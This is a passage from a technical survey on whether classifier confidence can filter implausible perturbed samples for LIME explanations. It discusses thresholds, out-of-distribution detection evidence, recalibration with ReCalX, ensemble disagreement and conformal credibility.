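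Work on accepting or rejecting predictions hasn't established which confidence measure is best. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compares the outputs (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22), where the first has the higher top probability but the second has the larger margin. Kuboyama then tested how well the highest probability, margin and entropy ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. The tests used two image classifiers on each of two sets of 10,000 images, and each measure did best at least once. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise recommends any of the three for ranking predictions by trustworthiness. But filtering perturbed samples is a different task, because a model can misclassify a plausible input.

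### What the probabilities leave out

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give a highest probability of 0.79, but their energy scores are 2.24 and 12.24.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using this difference to detect unfamiliar inputs. They show that

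$$\log c_{\max}(z)=\max_k \ell_k(z)-c_{\text{energy}}(z),$$

so the highest probability depends only on the gap between the top logit and the energy score, not on how large they are. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a highest probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image from a different dataset, of house numbers. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) makes a similar point about entropy, which can be close to zero for both easy and hard inputs.

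Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score equals the logarithm of an input's probability density plus a constant. This is true of a density defined from the logits, but ordinary training does not require that density to match the distribution of real inputs. The usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to all of an input's logits. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a high energy score indicates a plausible input.

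The energy score is also less widely available because it requires logits. Random forests have none, and a service that returns only probabilities leaves out the information that the score adds. Someone who can only query the explained model may therefore be unable to compute the score.

Another measure, the gap between the top two logits, doesn't have this problem, because it equals $\log(p_{(1)}/p_{(2)})$. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes it as robust to miscalibration and to temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant. Temperature scaling changes every logit gap by the same factor, so it preserves their order, but it can change the order of samples ranked by highest probability. In the cat, dog and truck example, the evenly split sample stays at 0.50 whatever the constant. The sample that leans towards cat rises to 0.67 if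 the constant is 0.5 and falls to 0.41 if it is 2.

### Choosing the threshold

A fixed threshold is the simplest choice, but how strict it is depends on the number of classes, because the minimum confidence of $1/K$ falls from 0.5 with two classes to 0.001 with a thousand. One way to compare thresholds is to measure how far each lies between this minimum and 1:

$$\tilde\tau=\frac{\tau-1/K}{1-1/K}.$$

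By this measure, a threshold of 0.8 with two classes is as strict as 0.73 with three, 0.64 with ten and 0.60 with a thousand. The rescaling accounts for the lowest possible confidence, but not for how confident the model usually is.

The share of samples that pass a fixed confidence threshold varies a great deal between models, as work on pseudo-labelling shows. In pseudo-labelling, a classifier labels new data and then trains on the labels it is confident about, which requires the same kind of threshold. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) uses this method to label images pixel by pixel. With a ResNet, an older type of image network, many pixels fell below a threshold of 0.34. With DINOv2, a large pretrained model, confidence was so close to 1 that almost every pixel passed. The paper therefore uses a threshold that rises with the model's mean confidence. It proves that the share of pixels this threshold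 keeps doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, provided that the distribution of confidence keeps its shape.

Perturbation makes a fixed confidence threshold harder to interpret. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) finds that common neural classifiers for tables and images are badly miscalibrated on the perturbed inputs that explanation methods use. A confidence of 0.8 on a perturbed sample therefore doesn't mean the model is right 80% of the time.

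A threshold can instead be relative to the model's confidence on the explained input, for example $\tau=0.8\,c(x)$. This always keeps $x$ itself. In the spam example, the threshold is 0.79 and all five samples pass. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, search for inputs that raise or lower a model's confidence, and use $c(x)$ as the default threshold. That would be too strict for a filter, because it would discard every sample on which the model is even slightly less confident than on $x$. A relative threshold also becomes lenient when the model is unsure about $x$. With two classes and $c(x)=0.6$, $\tau=0.8\,c(x)$ is 0.48 and removes nothing.

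Another option is to set the threshold at a quantile, such as one that discards the 30% of samples with the lowest confidence. This fixes the retention rate, so the user knows the number of queries in advance. But it discards 30% of the samples even if all of them are plausible, and keeps 70% even if almost none are. Quantiles also work poorly for models that return only a few distinct values. In the spam example, three of the five samples have a confidence of 0.83, so no threshold discards exactly the lowest two.

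If some real inputs are available, they probably offer the best basis for a threshold. Liu and colleagues set theirs so that a high proportion of real inputs pass, 95% in their tests. The user then knows how often the threshold would reject an ordinary input, and the real inputs don't need labels. Artelt and colleagues choose the threshold for their reject option from a curve relating accuracy to rejection, at the point where further rejections start to bring less benefit. A filter for perturbed samples can't use this method directly, because the samples have no correct labels to measure accuracy against.

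The explained input $x$ can itself fall below the confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the model's confidence on $x$ is 0.6. If the model's output changes smoothly, the filter removes $x$ and its closest neighbours, so the surrogate has to describe the model's behaviour around $x$ using only more distant samples, where the model is more confident. This could happen often with the thresholds that Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar use, because each is the classifier's average probability for a disease on images where it detected that disease correctly. Unless all these probabilities are equal, some correctly classified X-rays must fall below the average.

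The user should therefore compute $c(x)$ before generating samples. If it is below the threshold, it is better to run LIME without the filter. Lowering the threshold to just below $c(x)$ is a compromise, but with two classes and a confidence near 0.5, the filter then has almost no effect. If the user mainly wants to know why the model is unsure, the method of Artelt and colleagues is more suitable.

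### Classes can still pass at unequal rates

A class-independent measure treats all classes alike, but the model may be more confident about some classes than others. In the spam example, the model's confidence is 0.99 for spam and 0.83 for genuine comments, so a threshold of 0.9 kept only the two spam samples, the same two that the class-specific filter would keep.

Researchers who use pseudo-labelling often find that a model is more confident on some classes than on others. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) trains a model to sort tweets into three classes. After one round of pseudo-labelling, its mean confidence was 0.94 for tweets that describe a problem and 0.87 for another class. The paper suggests thresholds of 0.85 and 0.75 for these classes. *JointMatch* (2023) describes how easier classes supply more of the pseudo-labels when the threshold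 is fixed, and how the model becomes more biased as training continues.

Unequal retention can also occur within a class. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) found that a threshold of 0.95 selected distinctive images of the sky more readily than ambiguous ones with mixed clouds. It concludes that the selected images added little information, and that this was a bigger problem than wrong labels. A surrogate could likewise learn little if most of the samples that pass are ones in which nothing important changed.

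A common solution is a separate threshold for each predicted class. If $m_k$ is the model's mean confidence on inputs that it assigns to class $k$, one simple version is

$$\tau_k=\tau\,\frac{m_k}{\max_j m_j}.$$

The filter then compares $c(z)$ with the threshold for the class the model predicts for $z$. For the tweets, a threshold of 0.85 for the more confident class gives 0.79 for the other. For the spam example, a threshold of 0.9 for spam gives 0.75 for genuine comments, so all five samples pass. CW-BASS v2 uses the same kind of scaling. FreeMatch, a pseudo-labelling method that *Transferable Candidate Proposal with Bounded Uncertainty* (2023) describes, combines a global threshold with a local one for each class. FreeMatch's thresholds all start at $1/K$, where nothing is filtered out, and then change with the model's confidence.

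These methods are designed for training and don't transfer directly to explanations. A model may have low confidence on samples of one class because it learned that class poorly, and a lower threshold corrects for this. But perturbation may also turn $x$ into nonsense that the model weakly assigns to that class, and then a lower threshold admits samples the filter is supposed to remove. Computing $m_k$ from real inputs instead of perturbed samples avoids most of this problem, because real inputs show how confident the model normally is about each class.

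Retention rates don't have to be equal across predicted classes. If 95% of the samples around $x$ favour one class, forcing an even split would misrepresent the model's behaviour there. It is more useful to check the rate for each class and investigate large differences. Equal rates don't guarantee an unbiased surrogate either, because *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) derives a bias that any confidence threshold introduces into a regression coefficient estimated from the resulting labels.

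### Regression models and language models

A regression model that predicts only a single number, such as a house price, gives no measure of confidence to filter on. Some regression models also return a standard deviation or a prediction interval, and the filter can then keep samples where the standard deviation is small or the interval is narrow. Just as a classifier's filter shouldn't depend on the predicted class, this filter shouldn't favour particular predicted values. Uncertainty about prices usually grows with the price, so a limit of $50,000 on the standard deviation would remove most expensive houses and keep most cheap ones. Setting the limit as a percentage of the predicted price reduces this problem. However, a predicted standard deviation mostly reflects how much prices vary among similar houses in the training data, and it can be small even when a perturbed sample describes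 a house that couldn't exist.

When a language model acts as a classifier and returns a probability for each class, all the measures based on probabilities apply. *DialogGraph-LLM* (2025) uses a language model in this way to recognise what speakers intend in recorded conversations. It sets a baseline threshold at the average of the model's highest probabilities on recent data, and lowers the threshold for intentions that the model predicts less often, because few predictions of those intentions would pass a fixed high threshold.

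The class-specific mistake is easy to repeat when the output is free text. One can explain an answer by deleting words from the prompt and measuring how probable the original answer remains. The surrogate can reasonably model that probability, but filtering on it would discard every altered prompt that led to a different answer. The filter should instead use the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives to the altered prompt.

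Confidence is harder to measure for a model that generates text than for a classifier. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word fragments the model generates one at a time. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and an answer of 50 tokens only 0.005. A threshold on the product would therefore mostly select short answers. Using the average log-probability per token removes this direct effect of length.

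The same answer can also take many forms. A model that assigns a high probability to Paris being the capital of France may split that probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which makes its confidence look too low. One could sample several answers to each prompt, group them by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, but sampling ten answers for each of 5,000 perturbed prompts would mean generating 50,000 answers. Filtering by this entropy still wouldn't catch every implausible prompt. If a model reliably responds to garbled text with a request to rephrase the question, its confidence is high and the garbled prompt passes the filter.

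## Does low confidence mark an implausible input?

The confidence filter treats low confidence as a sign that a perturbed sample is implausible, but an input can have either property without the other. For a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Model confident | Model unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A clear photograph of a dog | A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side |
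| Implausible | A dog's head surrounded by flat grey patches | A photograph with the whole animal greyed out |

The filter correctly keeps the clear photograph and discards the one with the animal fully greyed out. It wrongly discards the picture of both animals and keeps the floating head. The filter's usefulness depends on how often these two errors happen.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A model can be uncertain about an input because the input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. An ambiguous input fits several classes, so more training data wouldn't help. An unfamiliar input resembles little in the training data. The filter is supposed to remove unfamiliar samples, but it uses the highest class probability, which only measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the classes.

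A small example shows how badly this can go wrong, even with a perfect classifier. Suppose inputs consist of a single number $x$ and come from two equally common classes. The first class follows a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1, written $N(-1,1)$, and the second follows $N(1,1)$. If $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the density of real inputs is

$$p(x)=\tfrac12\varphi(x+1)+\tfrac12\varphi(x-1),$$

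and Bayes' rule gives the probability of the second class:

$$P(\text{second}\mid x)=\frac{\varphi(x-1)}{\varphi(x-1)+\varphi(x+1)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

A classifier that returns exactly this probability is perfectly calibrated, and no other classifier could be more accurate. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter treats its inputs as follows:

| $x$ | Confidence | Density of real inputs | Filter at 0.8 |
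|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.242 | Discards |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.226 | Keeps |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 | Keeps |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.0000007 | Keeps |

The filter discards inputs between $-0.69$ and $0.69$, which make up about a third of all real data. It keeps $x=6$, although only about one real input in 3.5 million lies that far from zero. Moving away from zero in either direction, the density falls steadily and confidence rises steadily, so ranking inputs by confidence puts them in exactly the reverse order of plausibility.

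Filtering can therefore make a set of perturbed samples less plausible. If the samples are spread evenly between $-6$ and $6$, a third of them lie beyond $\pm4$, where only 0.13% of real data falls. The filter keeps all of these and discards 12% of the samples, all from the middle, so the share beyond $\pm4$ rises from 33% to 38%.

The filter does better when the classes barely overlap. With means of $-3$ and $3$, the density at zero is only 0.004, compared with about 0.2 at each mean, so low confidence does indicate a rare input, and the filter discards just 0.2% of real data. Low confidence is a reasonable marker for samples that fall in a gap between classes, but a poor one for samples on the far side of either class, which the filter still doesn't remove.

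### Evidence that confidence falls on unusual inputs

Real classifiers have many input features, so how they behave is an empirical question. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on one dataset and tested whether the highest class probability could distinguish its inputs from those of another. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random input from the first dataset gets a higher confidence than a random input from the second. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%.

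| Training data | Foreign inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Typed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

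These results support the premise that models are, on average, less confident on unusual inputs, but they also show that the level of confidence is misleading. The digit classifier was 91% confident on average about pure noise, and the AUROC was high only because the classifier was even more confident about real digits. A threshold of 0.8 would probably have let most of the noise through. Detection was worst for the weblogs, which were the foreign inputs most like the training data. This matters for filtering because many perturbed samples differ from a real input by only a few words or patches.

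A year later, *ODIN*, a method from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), widened the gap in confidence between familiar and foreign images. With a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, it cut the share of foreign images that passed from 34.7% to 4.3%. But ODIN slightly changes each input to raise the model's confidence, which requires gradients that someone who can only query the explained model doesn't have.

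Plain confidence hasn't become a much better detector since then. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports that an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 separated its own images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes, with an AUROC of 86%. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports 86% to 87% for several training methods on the same pair of datasets, and 87% to 94% when photographs of house numbers replace CIFAR-100. In some runs, ordinary training produced a network that confidently assigned house numbers to classes they look nothing like.

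A filter with an AUROC of 86% can still let through most of the images it should reject. When Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of real CIFAR-10 images passed, 72% of the CIFAR-100 images, 78% of the house numbers and 82% of the noise images also passed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) adds that these detectors do worse on models trained on a single type of image, like medical scans, than on the usual benchmarks, which matters because medical models are among those that people most want to explain.

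### Confident answers to implausible inputs

Hein and colleagues also proved that many neural networks become almost certain far from their training data. Their theorem covers ReLU networks, a common type whose output is made of linear pieces. The argument has four steps:

1. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
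2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The class with the largest slope $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
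4. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the region. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by a constant only makes the input move further out before the model is nearly certain.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then clipped the result to valid pixel values. The CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. Without the scaling, its average confidence on smoothed noise was 0.83. A digit network did much better, with an average of 0.46 and an AUROC of 99.8%, so the problem varies a lot between models.

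For tabular data, the danger depends on the sampler and the type of model. LIME's default bins keep each value within the range of the training data, whereas plain Gaussian noise can go well beyond it. A decision tree gives the same answer however far a value lies beyond its last split, so a random forest's confidence levels off outside the data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored training points, give nearly equal class probabilities far from the data, as the filter requires.

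One remedy is to train the network to have low confidence on noise. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes, without increasing its error rate. But its confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which are more realistic inputs, stayed at 0.76. Research on this problem continues. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) fills half of each training batch with generated samples and trains the network to have low confidence on them. Retraining doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing model, because it produces a different one.

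Evidence from text is closer to what LIME does, since it involves deleting words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left. In one case, the model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to "did". For a model that answers questions about pictures, confidence was 0.827 for "What color is the flower?" and 0.819 for "flower?".

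With the shortened questions, people's scores fell from 81 to 32 on the reading task and from 76 to 41 on the picture task. When Feng and colleagues showed them a shortened input next to one with words removed at random, they chose each about equally often. However, shortening sometimes lowered the model's confidence too. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, shortening a sentence to "dancing" lowered confidence from 0.977 to 0.706, so a threshold of 0.8 would have excluded the shortened input.

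Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found similar evidence for images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. CIFAR-10 classifiers stayed confident with 95% of an image masked, when people could no longer make out anything meaningful. Both studies searched for damaged inputs that kept the prediction, whereas LIME removes parts at random. They show that models can be confident on meaningless inputs, even ones made by deletion alone, but such inputs are probably less common among LIME's samples than these studies suggest.

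Even when confidence falls, it may not fall far enough to notice. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 classifier on its evaluation images. For a model like that, passing a threshold of 0.8 is very weak evidence that a sample resembles real data. In the extreme case, described in *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), some familiar and some unfamiliar inputs both get a probability of exactly 1.0, so no threshold can separate them. Drawing on work by Pearce and colleagues, the paper also suggests that such failures occur more often because an unfamiliar input's internal features overlap with those of a real class than because the model is extrapolating.

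### Unconfident answers to plausible inputs

The opposite error, discarding realistic inputs, is harder to study because test sets contain few examples of it. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, generate such examples. Their method starts from a distribution of realistic inputs $p(x)$, which they either write by hand or learn with a generative model. It then draws inputs that are likely under $p(x)$ and also give the classifier a chosen output $q$:

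$$p(x\mid f(x)=q)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(f(x)=q\mid x).$$

Exact matches are too rare to find, so the method accepts outputs close to $q$. Booth and colleagues used it to find images that a classifier rated about equally likely to be a corgi or bread, and digits that were assigned a probability of about 0.49 for both 1 and 7. A confidence filter would discard all of them. When they searched for digits equally likely to be any of the ten, the results were blurry and unrealistic, and discarding those would be correct. This fits the earlier observation that an even spread over many classes is a better sign of nonsense than a tie between two.

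The digit results weaken the case for the filter less than they first appear to. Booth and colleagues found few ambiguous digits in the test set, and most of those seemed to be labelling mistakes. They also needed a generative model that produced rather poor images to find ambiguous digits, and rarely found any with a better model. Handwritten digits may be a case where the classes barely overlap and real inputs are seldom ambiguous.

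For photographs, however, low confidence can also come from ambiguity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, looked at ImageNet images that human annotators judged to show objects from more than one class. Several classifiers were much less certain about these images than about other ImageNet images, even though the ambiguous images came from the same source as the training data. The classifiers' uncertainty barely separated the ambiguous images from images of classes outside ImageNet, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

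Li and colleagues argue that a better score can't fix the problem, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its classes is correct, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane. It may confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog if the picture contains a feature that dogs have and cats lack. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. For a set of striped textures, detection was no better than chance.

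Some of this evidence doesn't apply to the filter, because these benchmarks test whether inputs from another dataset can be detected, whereas the filter is meant to remove inputs that couldn't occur at all. One test used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. More than 95% of the sentence pairs from a different dataset for the same task passed the threshold. That is a failure for a detector of foreign data, but the sentences were plausible, so an explanation method would have no reason to drop them.

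A direct test would compare confidence with plausibility on the perturbed samples. Burger's experiment on samplers had the data for this, because it scored each sample by its distance to the 15 nearest real records and also queried the model on it. Ranking the samples by confidence and checking how many anomalous ones fall at the bottom would show whether low confidence marks implausible inputs for that model. Anyone with a few hundred real records could run the same test before relying on the filter.

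An adversary could easily defeat a confidence filter. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests images with tiny changes designed to cause a wrong prediction. Confidence separated them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.37 for the smallest changes and 0.02 for the largest. Both values are below chance (0.5) because the attack makes the model more confident. LIME's random changes aren't designed to do this, so the result matters mainly when someone wants to mislead the explanation.

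### Calibrating the model on perturbed samples

If the model's confidence is unreliable on perturbed samples, one response is to correct it. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) proposed a method for this, ReCalX, in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*. They tested it on more models and on tabular data in a longer paper, *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*.

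They measure miscalibration as

$$CE(f)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(P_{Y\mid f(X)}\,\|\,f(X)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The error is zero if, among all inputs that get a given set of probabilities, the true labels occur with exactly those frequencies. A perturbed sample keeps the label of the original, so a photograph of a bee still counts as a bee with half of it missing.

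Ordinary temperature scaling uses a single constant, the temperature $T$, which the user fits on intact inputs. ReCalX fits a separate temperature for each level of perturbation:

1. Define the perturbation level of a sample as the share of its features that have changed, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins.
2. Take about 200 labelled inputs. For each bin, make ten random perturbations of each input at a level within the bin, which gives 2,000 samples.
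3. Choose the temperature $T_b$ that gives these samples the lowest cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label.
4. When generating an explanation, work out the level of each perturbed sample and divide its logits by the temperature for that bin.

Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which class has the highest one, so the model's predictions stay the same. The user can also work from the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ from the logits only by a constant that cancels out, although heavily rounded probabilities would make the result inaccurate. The main extra requirement is labelled data.

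The longer paper gives the largest calibration error across perturbation levels. These are some of its results:

| Model and perturbation | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, patches set to zero | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ViT, blurred patches | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| ResNet50, patches set to zero | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Simple network on credit data, values set to mean | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
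| ResNet for tables on credit data, values set to mean | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

ViT is a transformer that classifies images. Ordinary temperature scaling worsened its calibration on perturbed images, though it helped ResNet50. This can happen when a model is underconfident on intact images but overconfident on perturbed ones. Fitting the temperature to the intact images then gives a value below 1, which pushes every output towards 0 or 1 and makes the model even more overconfident on perturbed images. ReCalX avoids this by scaling each perturbation level separately. Its benefit was small only in the last row. Errors mostly grew with the level of perturbation, but ResNet50's were worst at low levels, so a rule such as "trust heavily perturbed samples less" wouldn't have worked for every model.

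### Whether better calibration gives better explanations

Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort a local explanation. Let $\phi(x)$ be the explanation's importance values for $d$ features, and $\phi^*(x)$ the values that a perfectly calibrated model would produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1d\,\|\phi(x)-\phi^*(x)\|_2^2\;\le\;2\,CE^{\max}+\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)},$$

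where $CE^{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all the subsets of features that the method might perturb. The bound covers Shapley values and LIME. It supports the idea of calibrating on perturbed inputs, since a low error on intact inputs alone doesn't reduce $CE^{\max}$.

However, the bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice. For 95% probability, its last term is about 4.9 regardless of the calibration error. Taking the table's figures for ViT as $CE^{\max}$, ReCalX lowers the bound from 5.4 to 4.9. But a Shapley value of a probability lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the squared difference between two of them can't exceed 4 anyway. The support for ReCalX therefore comes from its experiments.

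Those results are fairly encouraging. The longer paper reports how much explanations changed under tiny changes to the input. For LIME with patches set to zero, the average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16 for ViT and from 1.35 to 1.19 for ResNet50, and it fell in every other combination of model and method tested. In another test, features were ranked by importance across a whole dataset, the top ones were removed and the model was retrained. On electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and 24% with the original one, which suggests that ReCalX found more important features.

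In their first paper, Decker and colleagues compared explanations with the parts of images that people considered important. Recalibration raised the rank correlation for ViT from 0.126 to 0.172 with Shapley values, but only from 0.157 to 0.168 with LIME. Agreement with people is also a questionable standard, because a model may rely on something people would ignore. Another drawback, for anyone who wants an explanation to be faithful to the model, is that a recalibrated one describes adjusted probabilities that the model never returned.

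Confidence still does not measure plausibility. A well-calibrated model should be 95% confident that an image of a dog's head on a grey background shows a dog if 95% of such images do. The classifier in the two-class example was perfectly calibrated, and the filter still failed.

### How recalibration changes the filter

Recalibration does change which samples pass a fixed threshold. With two classes and temperature $T$, a sample passes $\tau$ after recalibration if its original confidence was at least

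$$\frac{\tau^{T}}{\tau^{T}+(1-\tau)^{T}}.$$

For a threshold of 0.8, the original confidence needed is:

| Temperature | Original confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

Ordinary temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every sample, so its effect on a two-class filter is the same as changing the threshold. ReCalX can also change the order of the samples by confidence, because its temperature depends on the level of perturbation. Suppose the temperature is 1.1 for lightly perturbed samples and 2.5 for heavily perturbed ones. A lightly perturbed sample's confidence would then drop from 0.85 to 0.83, and a heavily perturbed sample's from 0.95 to 0.76. A threshold between 0.76 and 0.83 would keep the first sample and reject the second.

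When the temperature rises with the level of perturbation, the filter becomes stricter on the most heavily perturbed samples. This is probably an improvement, since those samples are more likely to be implausible. But the improvement comes from the level of perturbation, which is known without querying the model, and LIME's proximity kernel already gives heavily perturbed samples less weight. If a model is most overconfident at low levels of perturbation, as ResNet50 may be, recalibration could instead make the filter stricter on lightly perturbed samples. With three or more classes, even a single temperature can change how samples rank by confidence, as in the earlier example with cats, dogs and trucks.

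### Ensemble disagreement

Some measures of uncertainty try to isolate unfamiliarity. The best known uses a deep ensemble, a group of networks with the same design that start from different random weights. Networks that have learned the same thing from the data should agree, and where the data gave them little guidance they may differ. With $M$ members and outputs $f_m(z)$, the usual measure of disagreement is

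$$D(z)=H\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m f_m(z)\Bigr)-\frac1M\sum_m H\bigl(f_m(z)\bigr),$$

where $H$ is entropy. If two members both return (0.5, 0.5), the disagreement is zero and the sample is merely ambiguous. If one returns (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but the disagreement is 0.53 bits. A confidence filter can't tell these cases apart, whereas a filter on disagreement would keep the first sample and could discard the second.

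This fixes only one of the two errors in the example with normal distributions. Networks trained on plenty of data would all give a probability of about 0.5 at $x=0$, so the filter would correctly keep that input. But their predictions would also agree at $x=6$, so the filter would wrongly keep that input too. If one network has learned a slope of 1.8 and another 2.2 instead of the correct 2, both give the second class a probability of at least 99.99%.

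Opinions on ensembles differ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls them the de facto gold standard, including for detecting inputs unlike the training data, but notes that their advantage shrinks when the individual networks are well calibrated. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), most of the uncertainty from limited knowledge came from randomness in training, which ensembles capture well. Carter and colleagues also found that ensembles were less prone to confident predictions on meaningless fragments of images.

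On the other hand, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that disagreement is measured without comparing an input to the training inputs, so users have to check whether it rises on unfamiliar ones. It did not rise in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), which studied ensembles of networks for data made of nodes and links. The members of each ensemble learned such similar functions that they agreed even when the inputs had shifted and their errors had grown.

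*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that disagreement between ensemble members depends on how they were trained. If training always leads to the same best solution, disagreement disappears, however little is known about an input. In the paper's other case, a linear model with more features than training examples, training leaves part of the initial random weights unchanged. If those weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance between members at an input $z$ is $\alpha^2\|z_\perp\|^2$, where $z_\perp$ is the part of $z$ that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. The size of the disagreement is therefore arbitrary, because doubling $\alpha$ doubles the standard deviation between members.

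That second result is less discouraging for a filter than for someone who wants a true measure of uncertainty, because the length of $z_\perp$ is a reasonable measure of unfamiliarity and changing $\alpha$ doesn't affect how disagreement ranks the samples. A user could set the threshold from the disagreement on real inputs held back from training. Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Unlimited training data would remove a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, yet foreign inputs would still exist. In their test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting foreign inputs as its training set grew.

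Ensembles are hard to use in practice for local explanations because the explained model is usually a single model behind a query interface. Building an ensemble requires that model's training data and several rounds of training. The ensemble then measures disagreement between the new networks, and the samples they disagree on may differ from those unfamiliar to the explained model. Random forests are an exception if the user can see the predictions of individual trees.

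### Conformal credibility

Conformal prediction offers another approach. It compares a new input with a set of labelled examples, called calibration examples, using a score for how strange each combination of input and label is. If $s_i$ is the score of calibration example $i$ and $s(z,k)$ is the score of sample $z$ with label $k$, the p-value of that label is

$$p_k(z)=\frac{\#\{i: s_i\ge s(z,k)\}+1}{n+1},$$

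where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains the two quantities that follow from this. Credibility is the highest p-value of any label, and conformal confidence is one minus the second highest. Low credibility means that the input looks strange with every label. This is close to what a filter needs, and two labels that both fit well don't reduce it.

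*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) has an example in which the method predicts the species of an iris with 96% confidence but only 8% credibility. The flower's measurement of 6.8 was unusual for both species, but much more so for one than the other. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says foreign inputs in general should also produce high confidence and low credibility, and calls requiring a minimum credibility a "somewhat effective" guard against them.

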